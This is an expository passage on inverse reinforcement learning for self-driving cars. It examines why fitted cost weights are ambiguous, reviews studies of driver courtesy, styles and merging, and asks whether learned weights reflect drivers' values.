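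Sub-costs that rose and fell together on one road may not do so on a new one, so weights that fitted the old road equally well can favour different choices. Suppose two sets of weights both fitted the old road perfectly. The first puts 0.5 on lost progress and 0 on low speed, and the second puts 0 on lost progress and 5 on low speed. On the new road, the car can stay in a slow lane, driving 1 m/s below the limit and losing 10 metres, or take a short detour at the speed limit and lose 20 metres. Under the first set, the slow lane costs 5 and the detour 10, so the slow lane is better. Under the second, the slow lane still costs 5 but the detour costs 0, so the detour is better.

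Changes to the car can have the same effect. On a heavier vehicle with a longer stopping distance, plans that used to be safe may carry a small risk of a near miss. The near-miss weight, which the recordings did not determine, then affects which plan the planner chooses. With a weight of 10, it may choose risky plans that it would reject with a weight of 1,000.

Skalse and Abate prove a strong version of this point. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much somebody could lose by following one when the other is correct. In the original environment, all reward functions that fit the same noisy behaviour are at distance 0 from one another. If the effects of actions change even slightly in a single situation, some of those functions are at the maximum distance of 1. The same happens if the discount factor changes, except in environments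 where actions don't affect what happens next.

These results describe the worst case and allow any reward function, including one that gives every outcome an arbitrary reward. A weighted sum of ten sub-costs is much less flexible. If it includes a penalty for the risk of hitting a cyclist but no general penalty for passing, its weights can't represent fear of swerving as a dislike of passing. The weights could therefore transfer much better than in the theorems' worst case. But this protection comes from the engineers' choice of sub-costs, and it holds only if they included what drivers actually respond to.

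### When the model of human choice is wrong

So far, the program has had the right model of how people turn their priorities into actions. Skalse and Abate also asked what happens if that model is wrong. A program that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. If the learned reward function has to correctly rank every way of behaving, the standard noisy models tolerate a wrong noise level but no other error. If it only has to identify the best behaviour, one of these models (Boltzmann rationality) still works when people make mistakes in an unexpected pattern, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

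An error about how far ahead people look can do much more damage. Suppose a driver's cost function assigns 4 to the effort of passing a cyclist and 1 to each second of delay. The driver looks only three seconds ahead, so the delay from waiting seems to add up to 3, and the driver waits. A program that assumes the driver looks ten seconds ahead, and keeps the effort at 4, infers that ten seconds of delay add up to at most 4, or 0.4 per second. The driver then looks much more patient than they are.

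Skalse and Abate prove that for the usual models, a tiny error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions can produce a large error in the learned reward function. Very small errors in the observed behaviour can too, although their proof of this relies on reward functions that are almost zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors but more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore still worthwhile, although a nearly correct model is not guaranteed to give nearly correct weights.

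A model can be wrong even when it yields a unique answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two experts who share a reward function but discount the future differently. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, exactly one reward function (apart from an added constant) reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these functions did poorly on new tasks. Someone who assumed a single pair of discount factors would have found one function that fit perfectly, with no sign that it might do poorly on new tasks.

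### Weights or a safety threshold

Even the weighted sum is an assumption. Sarkar and colleagues compared it with a rule in which drivers first require enough safety and then consider progress. Each option gets its progress score if its safety score is above a threshold, and its safety score otherwise. The driver then picks the option with the highest score. This rule can still select an unsafe option. With a threshold of 0.5, an option with a safety score of 0.4 would beat a safe option with a progress score of 0.1.

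They looked for weights and thresholds that fitted drivers' choices in drone recordings from three settings. The ranges in the last column cover three assumptions about how drivers take account of other road users.

| Setting | Scenes | Weighted sum fits | Threshold rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning at an intersection | 1,667 | 100% | 68–72% |
| Entering a roundabout | 2,441 | 100% | 57–97% |
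| Pedestrian crossing | 288 | 100% | 64–100% |

The perfect score for weighted sums is weak evidence that drivers use them, because fitting a new weight to each scene lets the model match almost any choice. If waiting is safer and going ahead makes more progress, a safety weight of 1 fits every driver who waits, and a weight of 0 fits every driver who goes.

In most cases, the estimated safety weights were bunched near the low and high ends. Sarkar and colleagues interpret this as drivers tending to focus on either safety or progress instead of mixing them, but much of the bunching probably comes from how their program selected weights. From all the weights that fitted, it chose those that gave the driver's action the highest score. In the example of the right turn, the range runs from 0.39 to 1, so the program would pick 1. If the driver had turned, it would have picked 0.

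The thresholds averaged close to 0 and looked more stable, which may also be partly because of how the researchers chose a value. When a range of thresholds fit the driving, they plotted its midpoint. For example, any threshold from −0.9 to 1 fits the driver who waited to turn right, and the midpoint is 0.05.

Sarkar and colleagues also compared groups of drivers travelling at different speeds. The estimated safety weights differed significantly in 72% of comparisons and the thresholds in 42%. Where these differed, they were lower for faster drivers. Faster drivers may care less about safety at that moment. But they may also be more likely to go ahead for another reason, such as the difficulty of stopping in time, and the program would still give them a low safety weight.

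Predicting new choices is a better test because the predictions can be wrong. Sarkar and colleagues used 80% of the scenes to train a program to estimate the weight or threshold from speed, manoeuvre and setting, and then predicted whether drivers in the remaining scenes would wait or go. Weighted sums with estimated weights and rules with estimated thresholds both predicted better than a weighted sum with equal weights. Of the two, weighted sums did better at intersections and roundabouts, and thresholds did better at pedestrian crossings. A single fitted weight would have been a fairer comparison, since equal weights are easy to beat. Still, the difference between settings suggests that drivers may be less willing to trade safety for progress near pedestrians than near other cars.

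### Narrowing the range

Observing the driver in varied situations is the most direct way to narrow the range of weights that fit. Suppose the driver who chose to wait then meets a bigger gap in traffic, where turning scores −0.2 for safety and 1 for progress, and waiting scores 0.5 and 0.1 as before. If the driver turns this time, the safety weight must be at most 0.56. The two choices narrow the range from 0.39–1 to 0.39–0.56. If a third choice required a weight below 0.3, no fixed weight would fit all three. That would mean that the driver's priorities had changed, that the driver had made a mistake, or that the scores left something out.

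Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that people's behaviour in two environments can determine their reward function up to an added constant. This requires that they choose with a known amount of noise, that they have the same reward function in both environments, and that the environments differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition the two environments must meet. For driving, the difficult assumption is that the reward function is shared. If drivers have different priorities in the city and on the motorway, combining the recordings could produce weights that describe neither.

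Researchers can also choose the situations that drivers face. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who is free to design any environment needs only a few to remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing too little behaviour. The overall scale of the rewards still can't be determined. A driving simulator comes closest to this freedom and can include near misses that nobody should stage on a real road, though people may take more risks when they know they can't be hurt.

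Another option is to ask people which of two pieces of driving they prefer. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons could in theory determine the reward for everything that can physically happen. This requires people to compare pieces of any length and to make mistakes in a known pattern, more often when the two pieces are nearly equal. If people never made mistakes, their answers would reveal less, because they would show only which piece is better, not by how much.

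Learning from comparisons still requires a correct model of how people judge. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit with one of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. The researchers suggest that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. In an experiment with a simple grid world, this model predicted people's choices better than total reward did and led to behaviour closer to their preferences. Driving weights learned with the wrong model could give scrapes much less importance than people do.

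Whatever the data, researchers can report a range for each exchange rate instead of a single value. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the sets of weights that fit about as well as the best one. After the first right turn, one unit of safety is worth at least 0.64 units of progress, with no upper limit. After the second, it is worth between 0.64 and 1.29 units. Engineers could then run the planner with weights from both ends of the range to find the situations where the car drives differently, and record more of those next. The ambiguity is harmless wherever the car drives the same way.

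The car has to use one set of weights even when many fit the same driving. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to choose a reward function or behaviour when many reward functions fit. Picking any fitting function is simple but optimistic. Preparing for the worst one is safer but can be too cautious. They favour averaging over the fitting functions, but the average depends on how much each function counts. They show that even counting all functions within fixed limits equally can make some behaviours more likely than others before anyone has seen any driving.

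## What fitted weights have shown about drivers

Researchers have fitted weights to thousands of real manoeuvres and drawn conclusions about drivers, although many sets of weights can fit the same driving. Some conclude that drivers respond to something, such as the inconvenience they cause to others, because a model that includes it predicts their driving better. Others conclude that drivers differ from one another, or that they put one aim above another, such as safety above comfort. The recordings are fairly good evidence of which sub-costs to include, weaker evidence of differences between drivers, and very weak evidence of how drivers rank their aims.

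### Whether drivers are courteous

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, tested whether drivers take account of the trouble they cause. They measured this trouble with the other driver's own cost function:

courtesy sub-cost = max{0, other driver's cost now − other driver's cost in the best alternative}

Suppose the driver behind has a cost of 2 if nobody disturbs them and 5 if they have to brake for a car cutting in, so cutting in has a courtesy sub-cost of 3. If the other car instead lowered that driver's cost to 1, the sub-cost would be 0, not −1. Sun and colleagues chose this asymmetry because people tend to give losses more weight than gains.

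Sun and colleagues studied 153 changes into the left lane on Interstate 80 in California, taken from NGSIM, a US government dataset that tracks vehicles filmed from nearby buildings. They used maximum entropy to fit weights to 100 of the lane changes, once with ordinary sub-costs only and once with courtesy added, and then planned trajectories for the other 53 with each set of weights. The trajectories planned with courtesy were significantly closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. The researchers concluded that people are probably trying to be courteous.

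Testing on new lane changes mattered because an extra term almost always improves the fit to the training data. But a driver may leave room to avoid being hit from behind, not only out of courtesy. The ordinary sub-cost for closeness adds e^(−d) for each car at distance d. If d is in metres, a car 10 metres away adds only 0.00005. The courtesy sub-cost may therefore have been the only one that responded noticeably to a following driver at a normal distance, whatever the reason for leaving the gap.

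Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), three of the four people who later built DIPP, partly answer this objection in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used NGSIM recordings of 100 vehicles on another Californian highway. Their list of cost terms has one for the danger from the vehicle behind and a separate one for how much braking the car forces on others. For each five-second clip, the model scored about 30 candidate trajectories. The error was the distance between the driver's actual endpoint and the nearest endpoint among the model's three most probable candidates.

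With one set of weights for all drivers, removing the forced-braking term raised the average error on test clips from 2.68 to 3.41 metres. With separate weights for each driver, the error rose only from 2.07 to 2.20 metres, perhaps because individual weights can partly make up for a missing term. The forced-braking term therefore improves predictions of drivers' behaviour even when the model already includes the danger from behind. This makes courtesy a more plausible explanation, although drivers might also avoid forcing others to brake because they fear an angry reaction.

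Huang and colleagues also showed why a good fit to the training data can mislead. They normally let nearby vehicles brake when the car got in their way. When they made these vehicles keep to their recorded paths instead, the error of the individual weights fell slightly on the training clips, from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but rose on the test clips, from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. They explain that many alternatives end in a crash if the other vehicles don't react, which makes the driver's choice look more obvious than it was.

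### Whether drivers differ

The gap between 2.68 metres for shared weights and 2.07 for individual ones is the main evidence in the same study that drivers have different priorities. Both did much better than a standard set of car-following and lane-changing formulas, at 4.50 metres, and than assuming constant speed, at 4.99. (The learned models had an advantage here, since they got three guesses and the others only one.)

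The comparison also gave individual weights an advantage over shared ones, because their training and test clips overlapped. NGSIM shows each vehicle for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut this into 50 five-second clips, so the clips must start about one second apart. They trained on 35 randomly chosen clips and tested on the other 15, so about nine in ten test clips share roughly four of their five seconds with a training clip. The shared weights were fitted to 150 clips from just 20 vehicles, so most of the test vehicles were not in their training data.

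The individual weights may therefore reflect a minute of traffic as much as the driver. The same person will look patient when stuck in a dense lane and might look hurried in an empty one. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded movements of other vehicles with forecasts, the advantage of individual weights shrank from 0.62 to 0.41 metres. The difference is still clear, but a better test would fit weights to one trip and use them to predict the same person's driving on another.

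According to Huang and colleagues, Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard had already used maximum-entropy IRL to learn personal driving styles in 2015. Their program compared the driver only with the best trajectory under the current weights. Huang and colleagues consider the assumption behind this too strong, because drivers behave imperfectly and several trajectories may be about equally good.

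Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, looked for styles shared by groups of drivers. They used 270 drives through roundabouts in Germany and the United States, all with little interference from other traffic. Each drive had three sub-costs: average squared acceleration, average squared jerk, and average squared difference from a "desired" speed. A program first sorted the 210 training drives into three groups by the similarity of their sub-costs, then fitted weights to each group.

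A single set of weights for all drivers predicted the 60 test drives with an average error of 9.91 metres. Choosing among the three groups reduced the error to 8.67 metres. Fitting weights to each training drive separately, then averaging those of the drives most similar to the new one, reduced it to 6.46 metres.

These results are good evidence that one set of weights can't describe all the drives, but they show less clearly what differed between them. Sun and colleagues calculated the desired speed from the curve of the road, using the same formula for everyone. A driver who likes to take bends faster than the formula predicts would therefore appear to care less about reaching the desired speed, when that driver actually wants a higher speed.

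On real data, the averaging method worked best with 19 similar drives. In an earlier test on artificial data, where Sun and colleagues had chosen the true weights themselves, using only the most similar drive gave the smallest error. They attribute the difference to the real data being noisy and sparse. If so, weights fitted to one real drive are probably too noisy to describe its driver.

Ten students with technical training in autonomous driving then watched 60 videos of trajectories that the program had generated from the fitted weights. For each video, they said whether the driver preferred to keep to the desired speed, preferred to minimise acceleration, or had no preference. Their answers matched the three groups well. This supports reading the weights as a description of the program, since people could recognise a weight's effect on how it drives, but it doesn't show that the recorded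 drivers had those preferences. In a second task, the students compared generated videos with the real drive and mostly found that the group weights imitated it better than the single set did. This result is more relevant to the recorded drivers, but the students were still judging resemblance rather than motives.

*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a safety weight for each driver at two US intersections without traffic lights. A network set this weight from the map, the driver's destination and the previous second of everybody's motion. High safety weights mostly went with low speeds and gentle acceleration, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a conservative style. However, they measured speed and acceleration over the same second of motion that the network received as input, so a bold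 driver who had slowed down to let somebody pass could get the same weight as a timid one.

Replacing the individual weights with a shared set raised the error after three seconds from 0.37 to 0.41 metres at one intersection and from 0.37 to 0.47 metres at the other. These errors are small partly because the model received the driver's true end position as an input. Without it, the complete model's errors were about 1.5 to 1.7 metres.

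### A situation that looks like a personality

Recordings of public roads can't easily separate a driver's influence on behavior from that of the circumstances, because nobody controls where each car starts or how fast it is going. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink controlled both in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023). Nine pairs of people sat at linked computers, each person seeing the road from above and controlling one car with pedals. Two lanes merged into one, and the cars would collide if both kept their initial speed. The researchers told participants to keep that speed but avoid a crash, and told them that neither car had right of way. Each pair drove each of 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times.

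In five of the ten combinations where one car started with an advantage, the same car went first in every collision-free trial, regardless of who was driving it. In a sixth, the same car went first in all but one of these trials, and in the other four, one car went first in a large majority. Which car went first varied much more when neither had an advantage.

Position and speed had large effects on which driver went first. Siebinga and colleagues measured a driver's lead by how far ahead the car would be at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. In their statistical model, each extra metre of lead multiplied the odds of going first by about 3. For the same lead, starting 1 m/s faster than the other car divided the odds by about 30. The faster car usually started further back, which makes this result less surprising.

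Siebinga and colleagues point to an earlier study of real motorway merges that labelled drivers "courteous" if they slowed to let somebody in and "rude" if they overtook first. Many of those drivers may have done what almost anyone would do from the same position. In Siebinga and colleagues' own experiment, participants couldn't steer, and they met the same opponent 110 times, so they may have learned what to expect. The experiment doesn't show that personal style is unimportant on real roads, but it means that a difference between fitted weights is poor evidence of style unless the drivers were in comparable situations.

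### Whether one aim outranks another

The courtesy study shows how unreliable a ranking of weights can be. Sun and colleagues published the weights from both fits, scaled so that the weight on distance to the target lane is 1.

| Sub-cost | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Difference from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
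| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | | 98,900 |

Without a courtesy term in the cost function, the fitted weight on speed was 36 times the weight on jerk. Adding that term changed the ratio by a factor of about 12,000, making the weight on jerk about 340 times the weight on speed. Both fits used the same 100 lane changes and the same units, so the choice of units can't explain the reversal.

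A reader might conclude from the first fit alone that these drivers were in a hurry, and from the second alone that they wanted a smooth ride. Sun and colleagues comment on the better fit but not on this reversal. The courtesy term may have taken over part of what the speed term was explaining. Very different weights may also fit these lane changes almost equally well. The size of the courtesy weight alone does not prove that courtesy mattered most to these drivers.

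At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues found that training hardly changed the four weights that all drivers share in their model. These weights cover reaching the destination, smoothness, keeping up speed and safety, and are separate from the model's individual safety weights. All four started at 1 and ended between 0.99 and 1.02 after training on thousands of scenes. Chen and colleagues explain that they had already scaled the four terms to similar sizes, so equal weights were nearly ideal from the start.

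This may be right, but the weights could also have stayed near 1 because changing them had little effect on the training error. A network proposes the plan before the optimiser refines it, and Chen and colleagues note that the trained network can plan directly at test time. When they removed the terms for smoothness and speed, the error after three seconds rose by only 7 to 10 centimetres. If removing two terms matters so little, the recordings provide little evidence about whether their weights should be 1 or 0.7. Starting the weights at, say, 0.2 and 5 would show whether training brings them back to 1, but Chen and colleagues report no such test, so the result is not evidence that drivers care equally about the four aims.

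Huang and colleagues make the best case for ranking drivers' priorities. They conclude that most of their drivers gave priority to reducing risk from the vehicles in front and behind, while the importance of speed, comfort and other people's braking varied. They divided each feature by its highest value in the dataset, so the weights don't depend on the features' units, and the pattern recurred across drivers. The weights still need adjusting for how much each feature varied among the candidate trajectories, whose speeds differed from the car's current speed by at most 5 m/s. As in DIPP, the researchers set the collision weight by hand, in this case because the model predicted better that way. They also warn that the learned function is partly tailored to how they generated the candidates.

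### Letting the fitted model drive

If fitted weights capture what a driver wanted, a model that optimises a reward with those weights should at least repeat the driver's manoeuvre. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested this on a well-known model by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, of the kind planners use to predict how people will respond to a self-driving car. The model's reward function consists of terms for keeping a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

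The team fitted separate weights to each of 5,581 changes into the left lane from drone recordings of German motorways. They then ran each fitted model in the scene it was fitted to, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move. Every human driver had changed lanes without crashing.

| What the fitted model did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
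| Stayed behind the vehicle in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The table covers 3,279 models, because the fitting failed for the other 2,302 lane changes. In nearly all of these failures, the fitting was moving toward weights that *rewarded* the driver for deviating from the preferred speed. Siebinga and colleagues had used each vehicle's highest recorded speed as the driver's preferred speed, so a driver held up by traffic would seem to enjoy going slowly. The 40.2% figure therefore leaves out many drivers whom the model described especially badly.

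Even the models that changed lanes left smaller safety margins than people did. When they crossed the line, they were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for the human drivers. They were also closing on it much faster. At those speeds, they would typically have hit it in about 2 seconds, compared with about 5 for the humans.

Many of the crashes happened because the collision term depends on distance alone. Moving left into a gap between other cars therefore counts as dangerous even if all the cars are going at the same speed. The human driver moved into the gap anyway, and the program could only fit this choice by giving collisions a low weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the move adds 4 to the collision sub-cost and saves 2 units of cost by letting the driver keep up speed. The collision weight must then be below 0.5. If the model later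 stays in its lane and approaches a lorry, hitting the lorry might add 10 to the collision sub-cost, while braking costs 6. With a weight below 0.5, the crash costs less than 5, so the model doesn't brake.

The driver probably judged the gap by how quickly it was closing, but the model had no term for that, so a person reading that weight would conclude that the driver hardly minded a crash. Siebinga and colleagues recommend using time to collision instead of distance. They also note that fitting the weights made the effects of the poorly chosen terms worse. Weights chosen by hand might have led to lane changes at the wrong moment, but the fitted weights led to crashes.

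The model's horizon was only 0.2 seconds, or about six metres at the average speed in the recordings. Whatever its weights, such a model can't account for a driver who moves into a slow lane now to overtake a lorry later. Siebinga and colleagues also fitted each set of weights to a single lane change, but they doubt that more data would have helped much, since the main problem was the cost function's terms. The 40% result therefore applies to this model and not to IRL in general. According to Siebinga and colleagues, Maximilian Naumann and colleagues compared cost functions in several driving situations in 2020 and found substantial differences in how well they suited each one. A list of terms that works for motorway lane changes may fail at a junction, so each list needs to be tested separately.

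Most studies of fitted weights measure success by average distance from the human path, which can hide crashes like these.

### Whether drivers optimise

Many driver models assume that people roughly minimise some cost and that they do so continuously, adjusting the pedals at every moment. Siebinga and colleagues could check whether drivers adjust continuously because their merging experiment recorded pedal inputs, which cameras above a road can't do.

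Suppose a driver wants to return to a preferred speed and minimises the squared speed error plus k times the squared acceleration, added up over a long period. The best strategy is to correct quickly at first and then more and more gently. After t seconds, the remaining error is

initial error × exp(−t/√k)

With k = 1, a driver who is 2 m/s too slow would gain 1.26 m/s in the first second, 0.47 in the second and 0.17 in the third, so a graph of the speed would gradually flatten out.

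The participants' graphs consisted mostly of straight lines with sharp corners. People chose a level of acceleration or braking, held it for a while, then switched abruptly to another. Often they had already chosen a level by the time they gained control. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers don't continuously optimise, and that a squared penalty on speed doesn't describe their behaviour. Random error can't easily explain this mismatch, because the departures from a smooth curve follow a clear pattern.

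They suggest that drivers were satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. On this view, a driver looks for a new plan only when the current one no longer seems good enough. The threshold rule that Sarkar and colleagues fitted to drivers' choices rests on a similar idea.

Some form of optimisation could still explain the results. If moving the pedal takes effort or attention, drivers may prefer to hold it still, and a cost function that penalises each change of pedal position could produce straight lines. Siebinga and colleagues allow that people may partly optimise when they make a new plan. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the smooth, continuously optimised costs in many driver models, but not against every cost function. The task was also simple and seen from above, and drivers who can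 steer and feel the car move may behave differently.

Still, the finding affects how to read fitted weights. A program that assumes continuous optimisation treats every moment of a recording as a new choice. If a driver decides to brake and holds the pedal for two seconds, the program may count the second half of the braking as evidence of caution, even though the driver hadn't yet reconsidered. Huang and colleagues' model is less prone to this error because its drivers choose a whole five-second plan from a limited set. But its clips start about once a second, whether or not the driver made a decision then.

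### Useful predictions from a wrong model

Engineers who only need a car to drive well can often ignore which weights are the real ones, and a similar argument applies to predicting other drivers. To merge safely, a self-driving car needs a prediction of whether the driver behind will make room, but it doesn't need the driver's reasons. Siebinga and colleagues accept this in their study of lane changes, arguing that a driver model can be "good enough" even if it differs a lot from people, as long as the car that uses it still drives safely. They ask designers to work out how large an error the car can tolerate, but still to report how far the model is from human behaviour, since others may reuse it in a different car.

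The better models, with an error of about 2 metres after five seconds on a motorway, may be accurate enough to help a car choose a gap. The model that crashed or left the road in 42% of its own training scenes is harder to defend. If a planner speeds up because it predicts that a driver will stay in lane, it may cause a collision when the driver moves over. A planner that predicts drivers will close in as aggressively as that model did may be too cautious to merge.

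The defence also weakens the case for reading weights as facts about people, because it implies that a model can predict well without describing how drivers decide. At the two intersections Chen and colleagues studied, the model with readable weights had a prediction error of 0.37 metres at each after three seconds. GameFormer, a network they class as not interpretable, had errors of 0.39 and 0.35 metres. It predicted drivers about as well, although nobody would take its parameters as a list of what drivers care about.

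## Whether a learned weight represents a value

Interpreting a learned weight as a value assumes that the weights describe the trade-offs drivers make, that those trade-offs express what the drivers value, and that the car should respect what these drivers value. The first assumption is doubtful because very different weights can fit the same driving, and a model can predict drivers well without describing how they decide. Even if researchers solved those problems and knew exactly how much delay each driver accepts for another half metre of clearance, the other two assumptions could still be false.

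### What a choice shows about a preference

Economists have long debated a view close to the second premise. Under this view, called revealed preference, a person's preferences are just patterns in their choices. If that were right, a driver who keeps passing close to cyclists would, by definition, prefer to do so.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory untenable. The main objection is that a preference leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. Somebody who prefers x may choose y because they wrongly believe that x isn't available. For example, a driver who would prefer to go may wait because a parked van hides the empty oncoming lane. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had already called the notion of revealed preference unclear and urged economists to abandon it.

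People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A driver joining a motorway wants the car behind to make room, but the other driver decides whether to do so, so revealed preference theory implies that the first driver has no preference about it. Hausman adds that the theory makes explanations trivial. If "this driver cares a lot about time" only means that the driver hurries, it can't explain why the driver hurries. A planner's weight does help explain what the car does, because the program multiplies a cost term by it before choosing an action.

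The theory still has defenders, including the philosopher Johanna Thoma, to whom Hausman is replying. An engineer who only wants a compact summary of past choices may not need to take a side, but such a summary isn't yet evidence of what anyone values.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different worry in 1977, that economists were using a single ranking to describe what people choose, what is good for them and what they think ought to happen, although these can differ. A driver who badly wants to get home may still wait behind a cyclist out of a sense of duty. Hausman thinks Sen misdescribes how economists use the word "preference". In their sense, a preference already includes moral commitments, so this driver does prefer to wait. On either account, a learned clearance weight can combine concern for the cyclist with other motives, such as fear of a fine or worry about damaging the car.

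Skill affects driving too. A novice driver who brakes jerkily may hate the jolting as much as the passengers do, but a program that assumes the driver is competent will learn a low weight on comfort.

### Close following and speeding

Close following shows how much can depend on a belief. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) includes a rule for a simulated car to keep a three-second gap to other vehicles, which is 90 metres at 30 metres per second. A driver who leaves a one-second gap at that speed is only 30 metres behind the vehicle in front, and arrives just two seconds earlier than a driver who follows the same vehicle all the way with a three-second gap.

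Suppose the driver knows this and accepts some extra risk of a crash in return. The choice makes sense only if that extra risk multiplied by the cost of a crash is worth no more than two seconds. The risks in the table are invented.

| Extra crash risk on the trip, as the driver sees it | Most that a crash can matter to the driver |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 seconds of delay (56 hours) |
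| 1 in 10 million | 20 million seconds of delay (about 230 days) |

The driving is the same in both rows. If the real risk is 1 in 100,000 and the driver believes it is 1 in 10 million, a program that assumes the driver's beliefs are correct will set the limit a hundred times too low. It will infer that the driver minds a crash no more than losing 56 hours, and few people would say that describes their values. Drivers more likely underestimate the risk, have never noticed how little time they save, or just leave the gap everyone else leaves.

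Speeding is harder to interpret because it can serve opposite aims. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80, and notes that either speed may increase the risk of an accident. Over 20 miles, driving at 80 saves about three and a half minutes. One driver may speed to save time, while another is in no hurry and believes that keeping pace with traffic is safest. A planner fitted to either driver would learn a low weight on the speed limit.

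Observing these two drivers on an empty road might distinguish them, since the second would have a reason to slow down. It wouldn't distinguish the first from somebody who drives at 80 out of habit. Experiments that change what drivers know would help more. If close followers dropped back when a dashboard display showed them the gap and its risk, their earlier driving probably reflected ignorance more than indifference to safety. If they didn't drop back, the case for reading the weight as a preference would be stronger, though habit could still explain their driving.

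### Separating preferences from mistakes

A program can't learn drivers' mistakes and preferences together from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this holds even if the program knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a decision procedure p, which turns those wants into behaviour π. The procedure includes all the person's biases and errors, so that

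p(R) = π

The program sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some procedure connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the procedure that produces π whatever the reward function is. All of these descriptions therefore fit the driver who leaves a one-second gap:

| What the driver wants | How the driver decides |
|---|---|
| To save time, with little concern about crashes | Competently |
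| Above all, to avoid crashes | With far too low an estimate of the risk |
| To crash | By always picking the action that serves this aim worst |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |

More recordings can't distinguish the four drivers, because all four would do the same thing in every situation. This differs from the ambiguity in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an assumed procedure and can use new situations to narrow down the weights.

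Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple hypotheses, which is how scientists usually deal with silly ones, does not rule out the third and fourth descriptions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. Changing a description of a sensible driver into one of a driver who wants to crash takes little more than two minus signs, one on the reward function and one in the decision procedure, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. The habit description is among the simplest of all, because any description that fits has to generate the behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else. A realistic description would also have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer.

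That last step is weaker than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human biases and the failure of many attempts to find a simple account of rationality. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the true description is short. The result about reversed rewards requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length, as in any normal language.

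A better reply is that nobody fits arbitrary decision procedures to drivers. Weighted-sum methods assume that people choose roughly well, and many don't allow negative weights, which rules out a driver who wants to crash. This reply is correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann recommend more or less the same approach. They call such assumptions "normative" because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share such assumptions.

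Some of these assumptions are easy to accept for driving, such as the assumption that drivers don't want to crash. But that assumption doesn't rule out either of the first two descriptions in the table. Those are the ones that matter in practice, because a planner built on the first would follow closely and one built on the second would drop back.

Asking the driver is worthwhile, but it also assumes that the answer is sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. More broadly, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the idea that economists can uncover people's stable preferences by removing the errors from their choices. It calls the model of a rational agent inside each person "psychologically and philosophically problematic". If that criticism applies to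 drivers, some may have no settled trade-off between time and safety for a program to recover.

### People who supply no recordings

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. Hume's point applies even more directly to the third premise. If a program recovered drivers' values perfectly, it would still take a moral argument to show that a car should act on them.

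The cyclist in the recordings has interests too, but doesn't demonstrate how a car should pass, so those interests influence the learned weights only as far as drivers care about them. Suppose a close pass does the cyclist 5 units of harm in fear and risk, waiting does the driver 2, and drivers give harm to the cyclist 30% of the weight they give harm to themselves. The driver then counts the close pass as 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than 2, and passes. A planner that learned from such drivers will do the same, while a car that counted both people equally would wait. The 30% may describe drivers accurately, but cyclists never agreed to it. People who avoid cycling on that road because of close passes don't appear in the recordings.

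*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a planner also counts risk from other road users' perspective. It defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, which can differ between the two parties. A cyclist is hurt more severely than a car's occupants when the two collide. A driver may also be much less certain what a self-driving car in their blind spot will do next than the car is about what the driver will do.

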